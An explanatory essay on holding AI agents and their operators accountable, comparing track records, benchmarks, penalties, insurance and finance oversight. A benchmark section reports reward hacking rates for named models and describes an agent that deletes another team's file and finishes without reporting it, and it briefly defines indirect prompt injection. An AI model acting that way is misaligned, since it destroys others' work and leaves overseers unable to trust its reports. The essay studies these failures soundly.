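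Federal reporting covers crashes but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by car insurers, examined 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged, and judged that 22% were serious enough for a police report. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, these more serious crashes included 89 involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Only Waymo's mileage was available, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies or tell whether 10 crashes was high or low for the distance Zoox's cars had driven.

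Sixty-four of the Waymo crashes happened without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% reduction is smaller than the 82% in Waymo's own study, but the two studies cover different periods and IIHS included crashes that injured nobody. The IIHS study, done outside Waymo, still found a large advantage for Waymo's cars.

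Mileage is the hardest figure for outsiders to check, but Waymo would have had to overstate it more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human benchmark. Waymo would find it hard to keep an exaggeration that large from regulators, insurers and its own staff.

### Scores from 25 test scenarios

AI agents have no equivalent of the robotaxi record, but one new project shares several of its features. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which this happened, averaged over 25 scenarios.

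*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario it describes, someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting it.

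The tracker is better than most benchmarks because it identifies each model release, applies the same rule to all of them, publishes bad results and keeps a list of changes. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking how it graded a run. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it isn't fully independent.

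A score of 0.8% still doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats on 0.8% of its users' tasks. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents cheat and didn't draw them at random from real work, so nobody can calculate the airline's rate from the score. A real customer's request may offer no opportunity to cheat, or a much more tempting one. The tests also leave out the airline's own instructions, permissions and checks, which could prevent or cause mistakes.

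The sample is small too. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, but five attempts at the shared-storage task are weak evidence of how an agent handles a refund. If an agent never cheated in 25 independent scenarios, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its cheating rate at about 12%. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches the 8.0% Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored. The test can reliably distinguish a score of 4% from 63%, but not from 8%.

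Rankings also depend on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A company can use these scores to decide which agents to try, but it can only learn how often an agent fails at the company's own work by counting those failures.

### Updates, rare disasters and different settings

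Suppose the airline's agent has made 20 mistakes in a million cancellations, exactly the rate the airline advertises. Then the airline switches to a new model, which makes 5 mistakes in its first 10,000 cancellations. The new model's error rate is 25 times the old one's, but the combined record only worsens from 1 mistake in 50,000 cancellations to about 1 in 40,000.

Starting a new record after every update would prevent this, but each record might then be too short to establish a low error rate. The agent handles about 155,000 cancellations in a month, barely enough to show an error rate of 1 in 50,000 or lower even if it makes no mistakes. An airline that updated its agent every two weeks could never show that any one version met that standard.

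Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, arguing that dividing them would weaken the statistics. It adds that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown, and that it assesses each new version separately before release. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how the service has affected crashes overall, but the result describes Waymo's record as an operator more than the safety of the software now in its cars. The statistical argument for pooling also gets weaker as the fleet grows. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the March and June results. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had nearly 200 injury crashes over that distance, so Waymo could publish a useful figure for each quarter alone.

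The airline should publish a combined record and a separate one for each version. It could also give a new version a small random share of the cancellations while the old one handles the rest, and rerun difficult past cases such as Marta's. The airline could break a good agent without changing the model, for example by letting it search by surname, so a version has to include the instructions, tools and permissions as well as the model. The combined record remains useful for judging the airline, because it shows how often updates made things worse and how long the airline took to notice.

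Rare disasters are harder to measure. Suppose a fault could make the agent cancel every ticket on a day's flights, and the airline wants to show that this happens less than once in a million tasks. It would need about 3 million tasks without the fault. At 212 tasks an hour, that would take more than a year and a half, and the airline would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Waymo has a milder version of this problem. It does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Instead, it has simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

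Simulations like this are useful evidence, but they cover only the disasters that someone thought to simulate. Near misses also help, since the agent might try to cancel 50 tickets at once long before it cancels 5,000. For the worst failures, though, the airline shouldn't wait for a track record. It can require a person's approval before the agent cancels more than a few tickets.

An agent's record under one customer's settings may also be a poor guide to its performance under another's. If the same agent works for an airline that requires a booking reference and for one that accepts a surname, the developer's overall error rate describes neither. Waymo's record is similarly limited because none of the cities it covers gets much snow. Publishing results for each customer would be more informative, but many customers are too small for reliable figures and some would object. Developers could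 instead group results by the settings most likely to matter, such as whether the agent needs a reference number to cancel anything.

### Heart surgeons and the cost of being scored

Once a score affects someone's reputation, they have a reason to improve it in ways that don't help anyone. One example is heart surgery in New York, where the state began collecting detailed data on bypass operations in 1989 and published death rates for hospitals in 1990. The newspaper *Newsday* then sued for the figures on individual surgeons, and the state released them in 1991.

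Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994) that the risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery in New York fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, a drop of 41%. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that the death rate among elderly bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that elderly patients had more trouble getting surgery.

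Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Is More Information Better?* A surgeon can lower her death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. If she turns them away, a study of people who had surgery will show an improvement even if more patients die overall. Dranove and colleagues therefore also studied elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. They found that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania shifted surgery towards healthier patients, raised costs and led to worse health, particularly for the sickest. They also found that the report cards helped match patients to hospitals, and they limited their overall conclusion to the short run.

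New York also publishes death rates for angioplasty, a less invasive heart procedure. In a survey by Narins, Dozier and colleagues (2005), 79% of the specialists in the state who responded agreed that publishing the rates had in some instances influenced whether they treated a patient.

New York had expected this problem and adjusted the figures for risk. A statistical model uses factors such as age and kidney failure to estimate how many of a surgeon's patients would die under average care. The state then calculates:

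risk-adjusted rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

Suppose the statewide death rate is 2.5%. One surgeon operates on 100 very sick patients, of whom 5 would be expected to die, and 4 do. Her adjusted rate is 4/5 of the statewide rate, or 2%. Another surgeon operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom only 1 would be expected to die, and 2 do. His adjusted rate is twice the statewide rate, or 5%, so his record is worse than hers even though half as many of his patients died.

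Adjustment reduces the incentive to avoid sick patients but doesn't remove it. A surgeon may see that a patient is in worse shape than the recorded factors suggest, and 85% of the specialists in the angioplasty survey thought the adjustment didn't adequately protect doctors who took on high-risk cases. Hospitals can also record more risk factors. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the reported frequency of several risk factors rose sharply after the programme began. Better record-keeping may explain some of the rise, but the rise would lower adjusted death rates even if surgery hadn't improved.

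The airline's comparison between its agent and its staff needs the same adjustment. Suppose the agent passes most of the cases with several matching bookings to a person:

| | One matching booking | Several matching bookings | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 80,000 cases, 4 mistakes | 20,000 cases, 16 mistakes | 20 |
| Agent | 98,000 cases, 5 mistakes | 2,000 cases, 3 mistakes | 8 |
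| Staff's error rates applied to the agent's cases | 4.9 mistakes | 1.6 mistakes | 6.5 |

The agent made 8 mistakes and the staff made 20, but the staff would have made only about 6.5 on the agent's cases. This removes the agent's apparent advantage, and there are too few mistakes to show that either is better.

An agent that passes a confusing booking to a person may be doing what it should, unlike a surgeon who turns away a dying patient. The airline can reward this by scoring the whole service on the outcome of every request, including those the agent hands over. It also needs a definition of a difficult case that nobody can stretch, such as "the search returned more than one booking", which an auditor can check in the log.

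## Consequences

Suppose a fairly adjusted record shows that the airline's AI agent cancels the wrong ticket twice as often as its staff do. The airline could publish that figure every month and change nothing. It is accountable in Bovens's sense only if it might face a consequence, meaning a penalty, restriction, correction or repair that follows from a forum's judgement.

| Consequence | What it could mean after Marta's cancellation | Who bears the cost | Does it change the agent? |
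|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The airline pays for her new ticket and lost day | Airline | No |
| Correction | The airline finds her another seat | Airline | No |
| Fine | The regulator charges the airline | Airline | No |
| Suspension | The agent stops cancelling tickets until the airline fixes the search | Airline | Yes |
| Loss of a licence | The airline may no longer run such an agent | Airline | It removes the agent |
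| Contract terms | The airline withholds its fee or leaves the developer | Developer | Only if the developer responds |
| Insurance price | The airline's premium rises | Airline | Only if the insurer insists |
| Loss of reputation | Customers go elsewhere | Airline, developer or both | No |

A regulator could fine the airline a million dollars without Marta receiving any of it. The airline could also compensate her generously and still let its agent pick the first of two results. The order against Air Canada, for example, compensated Jake Moffatt but didn't require the company to do anything about its chatbot.

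None of the consequences in the table falls on the agent. When the airline dismisses a careless clerk, she loses her wages and her colleagues take note, but an agent has no wages to lose, and switching it off doesn't affect another airline's copy of the same model. Developers use rewards and penalties to train models, but that is a way of building a system, and someone at the company has to decide to do it. The consequences therefore have to fall on people and firms who can change the agent. A forum that wants fewer mistakes may also have to order a specific change, such as requiring a booking reference for every cancellation.

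Restrictions can hurt a company much more than fines. Cruise's penalties for its misleading crash reports came to $2 million. California also suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The cost of competing with other companies contributed to that decision, but the penalties were probably too small to affect it.

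### When neglect is cheaper than care

A firm that cares only about money will take precautions if the penalty it expects is larger than what it saves by neglecting them. The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). As a formula:

p × F > g

Here p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from neglect.

The airline's agent handles about 1.86 million cancellations a year. At the advertised error rate of 1 in 50,000, it cancels the wrong ticket about 37 times a year. If a program that compares the names would prevent all 37 mistakes and cost $30,000 a year, the airline saves $30,000 a year by doing without it. The penalty for a mistake here means everything the airline has to pay because of it, including compensation.

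| Chance of detection | Penalty per mistake | Expected cost of 37 mistakes | Is the $30,000 check worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | $7,400 | No |
| 50% | $2,000 | $37,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $10,000 | $37,000 | Yes |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | No |

Better logs could move the airline from the first row to the second, which is a good reason to improve them, but they raise only the chance of detection. In the last row, the log is perfect and outsiders find every mistake, but the check is still a waste of money because being caught has no consequences for the airline.

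Real firms are less calculating than this. An engineer may fix the search because she feels bad about Marta, and a manager may ignore a large penalty that is unlikely to come before he changes jobs. The penalty is also rarely zero, since a stranded passenger may never fly with the airline again.

A bigger problem is that a company can't pay more than it has, so a developer worth $1 billion has little more to fear from causing $10 billion of damage than from causing $1 billion. Penalties are therefore weakest, relative to the damage, for the worst disasters, and a forum has to rely more on restrictions that apply beforehand, such as a licence or a requirement that a person approve large actions.

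### From inspections to fines in Gujarat

Gujarat, where random assignment and back-checks made pollution auditors more honest, has also tested both sides of the deterrence condition. Over about a decade, teams of economists with some members in common worked with the state's pollution regulator, first on more inspections, then on live monitoring, and finally on automatic fines.

In the first of these experiments, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspections at one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The deterrence condition offers one explanation. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so extra visits did not greatly increase the risk of punishment for a plant with an ordinary violation.

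Duflo and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The regulator normally visited half of all plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. In the study's simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

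#### Live data without penalties

The next experiment tested better monitoring. In Surat, a centre of the textile industry, the regulator required factories to install devices in their chimneys that measured dust continuously and sent the readings to its server. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) describes a sample of 373 plants. After a pilot with 11 of them, a lottery decided when each of the others had to connect. The main comparison was between 141 plants that had to connect early and 139 that had to connect last.

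The regulator also adopted escalating responses. A plant among the week's five worst polluters got a text message. After two such weeks it got a letter, after three a meeting, and after four a visit from an inspector, who took a sample by hand. If the plant failed that test, it was supposed to get a legal notice. The manual sample was essential because the law didn't allow the regulator to punish a plant based on the continuous readings.

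By the end of the study, nearly all of the early plants were sending data and none of the late ones were, but the researchers found no detectable difference in pollution between the two groups. Average dust concentrations had fallen from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre, still above the legal limit of 150. Because plants without a live connection had also improved, the researchers couldn't attribute the improvement to the monitors.

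Sudarshan (2023), in *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India*, found that the regulator had sent the messages and letters and held the meetings, but the monitored plants were no more likely than the others to get a legal notice, or even a manual test. A very high result in a manual test made a legal notice more likely, while a very high reading from the continuous monitor did not. The law explains only part of this. It stopped the regulator from punishing plants based on the readings, but the regulator could still have used them to decide where to send inspectors, as its own ladder required.

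The trial doesn't prove that monitoring is useless without penalties. About 40% of the late plants had installed devices by the end, and having one may have changed how they behaved even though none was sending data. The research institute EPIC suggests that late plants may also have cut their emissions early because they knew these would soon be visible. Either effect would hide a benefit of monitoring. The measurements were also noisy, and one of Sudarshan's main estimates is compatible with anything from a 13% fall in pollution to a 29% rise.

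#### Live data with penalties

In 2019 the regulator started a market in pollution permits. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) studied 318 plants, all required to have monitors. A lottery put 162 of them in the market and left 156 under the old rules.

Each permit allowed a plant in the market to emit one kilogram of dust. The regulator fixed the total number, gave out 80% for free and sold the rest, and the plants could then trade them. At the end of each four-to-six-week period, a plant with too few permits had to pay 200 rupees for every kilogram it was short. The fine came out of a deposit the plant had paid in advance.

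The deterrence condition was easily met. Monitors ran continuously and their readings were now grounds for a fine, so a plant had little chance of escaping detection. Permits traded at 5 to 16 rupees, so the fine was at least 12 times the price of complying.

In the first period, two plants fell short and the regulator fined both. One had emitted 3,260 kilograms more than its permits allowed and had never paid the deposit. The regulator ordered it to close, then let it reopen two weeks later after it paid the deposit and a penalty of 652,000 rupees. Buying the permits would have cost less than a tenth of that.

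Across all periods, plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market started, only 66% of them met the old limit on dust concentration. Greenstone and colleagues believe compliance was so high because the fines were immediate and followed a fixed rule. Under the old system, the regulator could close a plant or seek a prosecution, but it rarely prosecuted because such cases were hard to prove. In a 2022 draft of the study, they add that the law provided no meaningful civil fines, so the regulator had few milder penalties to use.

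The plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less dust than the others. Monitors can't explain the gap, because both groups had to have them. Greenstone and colleagues re-examined the earlier rollout using the regulator's manual tests at 197 plants, and again found little evidence that monitors alone reduced pollution.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fines. The market also let plants trade, and it limited the total mass of dust instead of its concentration at the time of a visit. The regulator's cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the regulator then tightened it from 280 to 170 tonnes a month. Some of the fall in emissions came from this stricter cap, which might have worked with a different kind of penalty. But the cap would have achieved little if plants had obeyed it as loosely as the old rules.

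### How far factories resemble AI companies

The Surat percentages don't transfer to AI. Sudarshan warns that the monitoring results might not even apply in other Indian states, since the plants that managed to avoid the devices may be the hardest to regulate. Similarly, evidence from AI companies that invite outsiders in may be a poor guide to companies that don't.

Dust is also much easier to penalise than an agent's mistakes. A kilogram from one chimney is about as bad as a kilogram from the next, so a regulator can charge the same for both. But a wrong cancellation might delay a passenger by an hour or make her miss her father's funeral. And a chimney monitor measures the dust directly, while an agent's log will often record a mistake as a success.

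The factories also knew how to comply. The plants in the market all had pollution control equipment already and didn't spend more on it in response to the market, so they presumably ran it more carefully. AI developers often don't know how to remove a fault from a model, so a penalty may lead them to restrict what an agent can do or to withdraw it. That would be a good result if the agent cancels strangers' tickets, but a bad one if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

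Publicity probably matters more in AI than it did for the factories. Few people consider a textile mill's pollution when they buy a shirt, but an airline may well drop a developer after bad publicity about its agent. Companies that sell AI to the public may therefore respond to published records, even though the factories didn't respond to monitoring.

In Surat, consequences improved the records, and this result seems likely to carry over to AI. Factories there often bought the cheapest monitors and let them break. Sudarshan shows that the monitors sent data much more reliably after the regulator began to act on missing readings, and more reliably still when the market opened. He concludes that a regulator may need to commit to using the data before the technology works perfectly. AI logs may never become good enough without penalties, though regulators often want to wait for good logs before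 attaching penalties to them.

### Blaming the nearest person

A penalty improves a system only if it falls on someone who could have prevented the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where it doesn't. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they may have had very little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

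Suppose the airline has an employee approve every cancellation, 212 an hour, on a screen that shows only a surname. She has 17 seconds for each, and the airline disciplines her when she approves a wrong one.

The airline benefits from neglect while the employee is punished for it. She can't redesign the screen or hire a colleague, so punishing her will do little to deter mistakes. It could even make things worse, because the airline now has someone to blame and less reason to fix the search.

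In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but had not correctly predicted her path. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation.

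Vasquez wasn't doing her job, so she was more than a scapegoat. But Uber had asked her to watch a mostly uneventful road alone for hours, which people are notoriously bad at. A forum that examines only the last person who could have intervened will overlook the company that decided how much that person could realistically catch. Before penalising an operator, a forum should ask how much time and information she had and whether she could have refused.

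### Contracts and insurance

When the fault lies in the model, the airline may want the developer to pay, but their contract usually limits how much the airline can recover. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, often with exceptions such as fraud.

Suppose the airline pays the developer $200,000 a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If a faulty update cancels 5,000 tickets at a cost of $1,000 each, the airline loses $5 million and can recover at most $200,000, or 4%. It can't recover more from the developer even if its logs clearly show that the update was to blame. The cap generally doesn't bind the passengers, who never signed the contract, so they can still claim from the airline.

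Vendors have reasonable arguments for capping their liability. The airline decides what the agent may do, and a developer can't easily price the risk that one of its thousands of customers will let an agent cancel tickets by surname. Unlimited liability might also leave the market to the few companies rich enough to bear it. These arguments are much weaker when the developer caused the fault and only the developer could have found it.

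Vendors can accept more risk when customers insist. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what their AI products generated. An airline with enough bargaining power could ask for similar protection against faulty updates, but a small travel agency probably has to accept the standard terms. The protection could be a higher liability cap when the developer changed the model without notice.

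Insurers can charge for carelessness before anything goes wrong. An insurer covering the airline's agent has good reason to ask how the agent searches for bookings and to charge more if it accepts a surname. The insurer is then a kind of forum, since it can question the airline, judge the answers and raise the premium. But to set a sensible price, the insurer needs a scored track record, which few agents have.

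Insurers have taken different approaches to this uncertainty. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, released optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. A company may therefore learn only after a claim that its ordinary policy doesn't cover its chatbot.

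Insurers worry that AI losses can occur together. A bad update to a popular model could lead thousands of businesses to file claims in the same week, whereas a careless clerk makes mistakes at only one airline. Policies that pay only when an AI system performs worse than expected also have a gap. If the insurer knew that the airline's agent had always picked the first of two results, Marta's cancellation would be no worse than expected, so the policy would not cover it.

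Insurance can also weaken deterrence. The airline's expected cost in the second row of its table was $37,000, enough to justify the $30,000 check. If a policy left the airline to pay only the first $200 of each $2,000 penalty, that expected cost would drop to $3,700 and the check would no longer be worth buying. Insurance encourages care only if the premium depends on how careful the airline is, for instance if the insurer offers a large enough discount to airlines that compare names.

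### Whether punishment hides mistakes

People who expect punishment for a mistake have a reason to hide it, and nobody learns from a mistake that stays hidden. This is probably the best argument against consequences, because they could destroy the records that everything else depends on.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared eight hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) and found more recorded medication errors in units whose nurses rated their managers more highly. Her explanation was that nurses in those units felt safer reporting errors. The sample is small, but the study is a useful warning that a low error count can mean staff are afraid to report errors.

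Many software companies try to avoid this problem with blameless reviews, which Google's engineers describe in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). After a failure, the people involved write down what happened and why, assuming that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If the engineer who wrote the airline's surname search expects to lose her job, she may say that the agent malfunctioned. If she feels safe, she may explain that the booking-reference field kept failing in tests and that her manager wouldn't move the launch date, which is far more useful for protecting future passengers.

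Blameless review is a good way to treat the engineer, but it need not excuse the airline. A regulator can promise not to use the engineer's account against her and still make the airline compensate Marta and fix the search. Aviation already combines protection for people who report their own mistakes with penalties for airlines. The protection shouldn't cover lying, since forgiving omissions like those in Cruise's crash reports would make reporting less honest.

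Firms hide mistakes too, but regulators may be able to use the deterrence condition to get them to report. Suppose the airline discovers that an update wrongly cancelled 50 tickets. The fine is $100,000, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out on its own. Apart from compensation, which the stranded passengers will claim either way, reporting the fault costs the airline $100,000 and staying silent costs an average of $20,000, so a purely self-interested airline says nothing. If the regulator cuts the fine to $30,000 for airlines that report promptly and raises it to $200,000 for those that don't, silence costs an average of $40,000 and reporting is cheaper.

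To deal with concealment, the regulator of Surat's emissions market filled gaps in a plant's monitoring data with a high estimate, which rose as more data went missing. A plant that sent almost nothing for a week was charged for about twice the average plant's emissions, so unplugging the monitor rarely saved money. The rule could be unfair to plants with a good reason for missing data. After the Covid lockdown, it assigned high emissions to many plants that were closed, and the regulator gave them extra permits to compensate.

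A forum could treat missing AI logs similarly and count every unrecorded cancellation as wrong unless the airline could show otherwise. Like the tribunal's adverse inference against Air Canada, this would hold the company responsible for gaps in its own evidence. But the forum would need to know how many cancellations there were. Lower fines for companies that report their errors also work only if unreported errors are likely enough to be discovered. If the chance of discovery in the 50-ticket example were 5% instead of 20%, silence would cost the airline $10,000 on average, even with the higher fine. The airline would still do better to say nothing unless the regulator had its own copy of the log or checked a random sample of tickets with the passengers who had held them.

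## How finance connects records to accountability

Stock-market regulators in the United States have their own copy of order records. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2012, brokers and exchanges must report every stage of each order for listed shares and options to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. If a broker leaves out a trade, the exchange's report of that trade will have no matching broker report.

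SEC Rule 17a-4 also requires brokers to keep their own business communications for three years and core trading records for six. They must store these in a form that either prevents changes or preserves the original when someone changes a record.

These rules only produce evidence. Finance has separate rules for independently checking a company's figures, testing a bank's risk model against actual results, and naming an executive who has to answer for failures. Many followed a scandal, and some work much better than others.

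### Inspecting the auditors

Every US public company must hire an outside auditor to check its annual accounts. For decades, audit firms reviewed one another's work. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the job of reviewing audit firms to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

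The company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor fails two of the tests of independence. The PCAOB is more independent because the SEC appoints its members, most of its money comes from fees that public companies and brokers must pay by law, and its inspectors choose which audits to review. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, they found the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors favour risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and an auditor with too little evidence may still have reached the right answer.

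Inspections lose much of their value if the auditor knows in advance which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB employees hired by the audit firm KPMG helped its senior staff obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The senior staff then reworked some of the files. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal exams. Gujarat's random back-checks kept auditors from knowing in advance which of their work would be checked.

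### Challenging a bank's models

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was a letter called SR 11-7, which asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understood the model, had no stake in its approval and had enough influence to get it changed. These challengers were independent of the model's builders but usually worked for the same bank. Government examiners could read their work, though, which gave the bank a reason to take the challengers seriously.

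US regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still advises banks to compare a model's outputs with what happened. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

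A footnote in the revised interagency guidance on model risk management excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit score but not an agent that moves customers' money. The bank is supposed to use its general risk management to choose suitable controls for the agent. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and agents.

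The exclusion is defensible because the guidance covers models that turn data into an estimate, and an agent that takes dozens of steps needs different tests. But the exclusion leaves examiners without a shared standard for the systems banks have the least experience with.

### Backtesting: a track record with a price

Banks that trade in financial markets must hold capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. Regulators let some banks use their own models to calculate how much they need, which gives those banks a reason to understate their risk. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, addressed this by linking the requirement to each model's track record. Its standards take effect when countries write them into their own rules.

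The bank's model produces a value-at-risk figure each day. If the 99% one-day figure is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a bank with a correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

Bad luck will sometimes produce more. If the days are independent, the chance that a correct model has exactly k exceptions is

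P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting” in conjunction with the internal* (1996) uses these probabilities to define green, yellow and red zones, each with its own consequences. The bank multiplies its estimate of risk by the number in one of the last two columns to get its basic capital requirement:

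| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance with a correct model | Original multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 6.7% | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 2.7% | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.0% | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.3% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.1% | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.025% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A correct model therefore has a 10.8% chance of falling in the yellow zone and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of falling in the red. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* applies the current multipliers to a different measure of risk, based on the average loss on very bad days during a period of stress. Under both the earlier and current multipliers, a bank in the red zone needs a third more capital than one in the green.

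The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off could separate good models from bad ones. Its 1996 figures also give the chances for models that cover fewer days than they should:

| Days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.025% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

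A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still looks fine in 44% of years. The 1996 rules therefore presume against a bank in the yellow zone, which has to show that its model is sound to avoid the higher multiplier. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic. The Committee allowed banks to avoid it only in the most extraordinary circumstances, when a sudden change in the markets had caused all the exceptions at once.

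#### Closing the loopholes

Much of the current standard defines what counts as a loss. A bank's traders may change their positions after the model has run, so a loss that day might not mean the model was wrong. Fee income could also hide a trading loss. Banks therefore calculate both the actual result and a hypothetical result that assumes the positions stayed the same, and leave fees and commissions out of both. They count exceptions separately for each and use the higher total. A day with missing figures normally counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its total by losing data.

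The multiplier alone wouldn't deter a cynical bank. Suppose an honest estimate of the bank's risk is $100 million, so the original multiplier of 3 gives a capital requirement of $300 million. If the bank halved its estimates, it would land in the red zone, with about 30 exceptions a year if its daily results followed a normal distribution. Its multiplier would rise to 4, but its requirement would fall to 4 × $50 million, or $200 million.

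Supervisors need a harsher option, and they can forbid a bank to use its model. Under the current standard, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level must also switch to a standard formula for calculating its capital. A bank that halved its figures would therefore probably lose the advantage it wanted.

Another weakness of backtesting is that the zones depend on the number of exceptions, not their size. A bank whose losses exceed its $10 million figure four times, by $100,000 each time, is in the green zone, and so is one whose losses exceed it once by $500 million. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors are supposed to worry more about large misses, but that is a matter of judgement. Results from a year of calm markets are also little evidence of how a model will do in a crash.

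### Naming an executive

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Certification makes it harder for executives to claim that they weren't responsible for the accounts, but prosecutors still have to prove what they knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the company's accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

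The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires less proof of an executive's state of mind. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her even if she didn't know about the breach, as long as it shows that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

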